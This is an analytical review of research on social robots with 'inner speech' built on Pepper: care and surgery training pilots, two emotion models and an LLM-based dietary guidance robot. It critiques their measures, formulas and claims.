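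A questionnaire after one game probably cannot measure phronesis. *Artificial consciousness*, a discussion of ethical AI that mentions the Palermo experiments, follows Aristotle in treating wisdom as a practice that people acquire through experience. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes a validated measure of phronesis from the Jubilee Centre at the University of Birmingham, based on a model with four components. One component is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. Awareness of a resident's needs fits that component well but leaves out much of the rest of the model, such as weighing one virtue against another. Some psychologists doubt that the whole concept can be measured at all, and *Wisdom in the digital age* reports Lapsley's objection that a single measure can hardly capture it.

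There is also a simpler explanation for the result. If the robot mentions aloud what a person with dementia might find difficult, a participant can make a good choice by taking the hint. That could be useful in a nursing home, but it wouldn't show that participants had become wiser. A better test would have them set a second table alone, for a resident with different needs. It would also include a control robot that gives participants the same information by speaking to them directly.

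Later papers make the care study's result sound more practical than it was. In their paper on the surgery pilot, Pipitone and colleagues write that the care study showed caregivers becoming "more attuned to the patients' needs", but the resident existed only in a game and some participants had never been caregivers.

### Surgery: two people and a virtual instrument table

Before an operation, a nurse lays out the instruments so that the ones the surgeon needs first are easiest to reach. Pipitone and colleagues built a training version of this task, in which people drag pictures of instruments onto a green cloth shown on a tablet while Pepper teaches them. They tried it with a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background, but not with any operating-room nurses, the people it is meant to train.

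Each participant had a lesson with inner speech, then one on a different operation without it. In the first lesson, touching an instrument started the rehearsal loop. For the suture scissors, Pepper said that they cut sutures in the middle phase of surgery and that their position was "in the second row on the fourth point". After the participant put the instrument down, Pepper commented on whether the position was right. In the second lesson, Pepper only answered questions and moved instruments on request.

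Afterwards, the team reported these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Measure | Surgeon, with inner speech | Non-expert, with inner speech | Surgeon, without | Non-expert, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reassurance | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Reinforcement of learning | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The lesson with inner speech received the better rating on every measure, but the two lessons also differed in other ways. The lesson with inner speech always came first, when the robot was newest to the participant. It was also the only one in which Pepper gave the correct position without being asked and offered feedback. The study therefore compared a tutor that helps unprompted with one that waits for questions, and most learners would probably prefer the first, whether or not it seemed to be talking to itself.

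The questionnaire is another problem, because most of its questions had participants compare the two sessions, for example by saying whether they trusted the robot more in the first. Pipitone and colleagues do not explain how they got a separate score for each session from such questions. Almost the same question about trust also counts towards reassurance, so the two measures overlap. The team also rounded the averages up, which can exaggerate small differences. The trust score is based on three questions, so a single answer one point higher could raise the average from 3 to 3.33 and the rounded score from 3 to 4, which could account for the whole gap in trust.

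The learning scores are the participants' own opinions of what they had learned. In a test at the end, they had to place instruments within a time limit, but the team used it to make them aware of what they knew and reports no results. A researcher stayed in the room throughout, which the participants also found reassuring.

Pipitone and colleagues state that the pilot "does not aim to provide statistically robust conclusions". They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that the results indicate that inner speech improves understanding, reassurance and perceived learning. The pilot does show that a surgeon and a beginner could both use the system, and that both preferred the more talkative lesson.

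### Emotion that begins in a simulated body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that emotions begin with changes in the body, which the brain registers and uses to make decisions. In *Inner Speech and Damasio's Theory for Modelling Robot's Emotions*, Corvaia, Pipitone and Chella (2025) combined this theory with inner speech in a program called SUSAN. Corvaia's doctoral thesis, *Robots’ Inner Speech Meets Theories of Emotion*, includes this work and explains how the program operates.

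SUSAN turns what the robot perceives into labels and looks up the concepts that match them. Each concept is linked to stored physical reactions in eight parts of Pepper's body, such as the head, chest and hands. The program averages these reactions and compares the result with a set of body maps, one for each emotion. The maps come from Nummenmaa's research on where in the body people feel different emotions. SUSAN picks the emotion whose map is the closest match.

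Pepper's inner speech begins only then, with the question "What's happening to me?" In the thesis's example, it answers that it feels a burning sensation in its chest, probably because of a faster heart rate and rapid breathing. It asks "Why?" and concludes that someone has put the spoon in the wrong place. Finally, it asks what it can do and decides to try to move the spoon.

This is less transparent than the 2021 table-setting system. Pepper's remark about its chest takes a number from a map of the human body and describes it as a human sensation. Pepper has no heart or lungs, so no sensor measured what the remark describes. A listener learns correctly that the spoon caused the reaction, but is misled about what happened inside the robot.

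### Emotion that begins with an evaluation

Pipitone and colleagues' 2026 emotion model instead uses appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, including whether they wanted it and whether they can do anything about it. In this model, inner speech comes before the emotion because it collects the facts for the evaluation.

In one example, a person tells Pepper in a harsh voice to put the bread plate where the water glass belongs. The rehearsal loop looks up the request, the rule, the state of the robot and the conditions in the room, and goes no more than two steps beyond the concepts it started with. Pepper says, among other things, that the location is wrong, that its battery is good and that the voice is harsh. The program then calculates the following values:

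| Quantity | How the program calculates it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a bad outcome | 0.9 for breaking a rule, minus 0.1 for a good battery and 0.1 for good working conditions | 0.7 |
| Change in likelihood (x) | Difference from the previous likelihood, which starts at zero | 0.7 |
| Disorder in the surroundings (k) | −0.5 for a little noise and −1 for a harsh voice | −1.5 |
| Controllability | x² − 1 ÷ (size of k × x) | −0.46 |
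| Changeability | size of k × x | 1.05 |
| Desirability | 1 for a wanted outcome, −1 for an unwanted one | −1 |
| Placement | Falls as the plate gets further from its correct position | −0.31 |
| Recovery | 1 if there is still a chance to correct the mistake, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Adding the last five values, with changeability counted as negative, gives −1.82. The program rescales this sum to between −1 and 1, giving a valence (how pleasant the situation is) of −0.56. A second number, arousal, depends on Pepper's battery and temperature and comes to 0.4.

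The two numbers mark a point on a map of emotions developed by the psychologist James Russell. The program measures the distance from that point to five fixed points that represent angry, happy, afraid, annoyed and sad. The nearest is "annoyed", and the distance corresponds to medium intensity. Pepper then says the emotion aloud, adding "very" if the intensity is high or something like "a bit" if it is low.

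Pipitone and colleagues present the formulas as one way of reproducing the general patterns found in people, and say that other numbers could also work. They want disorder to make a situation less controllable, but if k in this example goes from −1.5 to −3, which means more disorder, the formula for controllability gives a higher value, about 0.01 instead of −0.46. The formula also requires dividing by zero when k is zero, which happens in a quiet room with a partner whose face and voice are neutral.

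The valence also depends heavily on the placement value, which jumps to 13 when the partner moves the bread plate to the correct position. The team chose that number while tuning the model. Pepper is "happy" in this example mainly because of this large bonus. The other terms add up to −1.74, so without it the valence before rescaling would be negative.

### Comparison with people and with EMA

To see whether the appraisal model resembles human emotion, Pipitone and colleagues compared it with EMA, an established computer model by Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch. They judged both against the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which records how healthy adults evaluate stressful episodes as they develop. Some episodes involve a bad event that might be put right, and others involve an approaching loss.

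The team looked at how controllability, changeability and valence changed from the start to the middle of each type of episode. The root-mean-square error over six changes was 0.83 for the Palermo model and 1.13 for EMA. As a loss approaches, people feel less and less able to control it. The Palermo model's controllability score also falls, whereas EMA's stays at zero throughout.

But people's scores barely changed between the two stages. A model that predicted no change would have had an error of about 0.32, much lower than that of either the Palermo model or EMA. The Palermo model predicts the direction of several changes correctly but overestimates their size, and its lower error than EMA's is not strong evidence that it evaluates events as people do.

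The comparison also provides little evidence about inner speech, because a silent program with the same likelihoods would have produced the same results. The team stored the likelihoods for each episode in the robot's memory in advance, and the inner speech retrieved them and passed them to the formulas.

### What observers recognised

The researchers also tested both emotion models with human observers, who watched Pepper and an actor set a virtual table. The actor made deliberate mistakes to provoke a reaction. After each scene, the observers described what had happened in their own words, then chose the robot's emotion from a list of five.

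In the test of the Damasio model, 53 students aged 18 to 20 watched five scenes at a high school in Palermo. When describing each scene, more than 70% of them mentioned or implied an emotion. About 90% chose the emotion the model had produced.

Pipitone and colleagues tested the appraisal model with university students, whose number they give as 54 in one place and 57 in another. The students watched five live scenes with Pepper and two videos with Nao, a smaller humanoid. Half of their descriptions named an emotion and another 16% implied one. About 80% of the students chose the intended emotion, although fewer did for one scene. Of those who chose correctly, 68% also thought the emotion suited the situation, 10% thought it didn't, and most of the others left that question blank.

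These figures are far above the 20% that random guessing would give, but the task may have been easy. The appraisal model has the robot say the name of its emotion, so an observer who was listening could pick that word from the list. With SUSAN, Pepper's chest tablet can show the emotion's name and picture. The descriptions in people's own words are better evidence, because nobody had told the observers to look for emotions. They show that observers noticed the robot's emotional talk. Neither study had observers watch the same scenes without inner speech, so neither shows how much inner speech helped.

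Corvaia and colleagues nevertheless write that their results support "a more empathetic and emotionally connected relationship" between people and robots. The observers never worked with the robot, and neither of the two questions was about empathy or connection.

The two papers also differ on whether the robot experiences emotions. The 2025 paper says that the model makes a robot "able to experience emotions". In 2026, Pipitone and colleagues define the robot's emotional states as computational representations that "do not imply subjective feelings, consciousness, or phenomenological experience". The 2026 position is more defensible because neither program needs feelings to work. But Pipitone and colleagues end the 2026 paper by looking forward to robots that can explain "not only what they feel, but why".

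That choice of words matters because Pipitone and colleagues also argue that inner speech protects people from being deceived, since it lets them hear the symbolic steps that lead to an emotion. They admit that a robot that reflects on itself aloud may seem more like a conscious being. They did not ask the observers whether they thought the robot really felt annoyed, though the answers would have helped show which effect is stronger.

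### Diet: inner speech from a language model

Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, replaced most of the hand-written dialogue with a large language model, Llama 3. Their Pepper robot can register a new user, give information about a dish or plan a meal. The researchers, who include Chella, work in Palermo and Genoa.

The system stores its facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked items that records which dishes contain which allergens and what each user needs to eat. When someone makes a request, the language model identifies which of the three tasks they want. The inner speech module then checks whether the request contains enough information and writes its reasoning as notes. If something is missing, such as a new user's allergies, Pepper asks for it. Otherwise, the language model turns the request into a database query.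 For a meal plan, a separate logic program searches for a combination of safe dishes that comes close to the user's nutritional targets. The language model then explains the result.

In this system, inner speech determines whether the robot asks another question or goes ahead. It is also much faster than in 2021, when Pepper took about a minute to start moving. The inner speech step took an average of one second over 20 test requests. A complete answer about a dish took 5.6 seconds, and a meal plan chosen from 150 dishes took about 14. Belcamino and colleagues consider this acceptable for single questions but too slow for natural conversation.

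The researchers also tested whether people could understand the inner speech. Fourteen participants received 21 samples of it without the user's request or Pepper's reply. They had to write down what the user wanted and what the robot was going to do. Each answer could earn three points: one for the robot's aim, one for the information it needed and one for whether the user had supplied enough. The average score was 2.81, excluding three samples in which the user had asked for something the system couldn't do. The lowest score was 2.00, for a sample in which the user changed the subject halfway through.

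This is a better test of transparency than the true-or-false verdict in the table-setting experiment, because it checks whether people's explanations are correct. But it has no comparison group, and people might have understood just as well from an ordinary reply such as "I need to know your allergies before I can add you." The samples also came from a system with only three tasks, which makes the robot's aim fairly easy to guess.

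Belcamino and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "strengthens trust" and that they validated this with the timing tests and the small user study. Neither the tests nor the study measured trust or the quality of the meal plans. In their conclusion, they leave the effect of inner speech on trust to a future user study.
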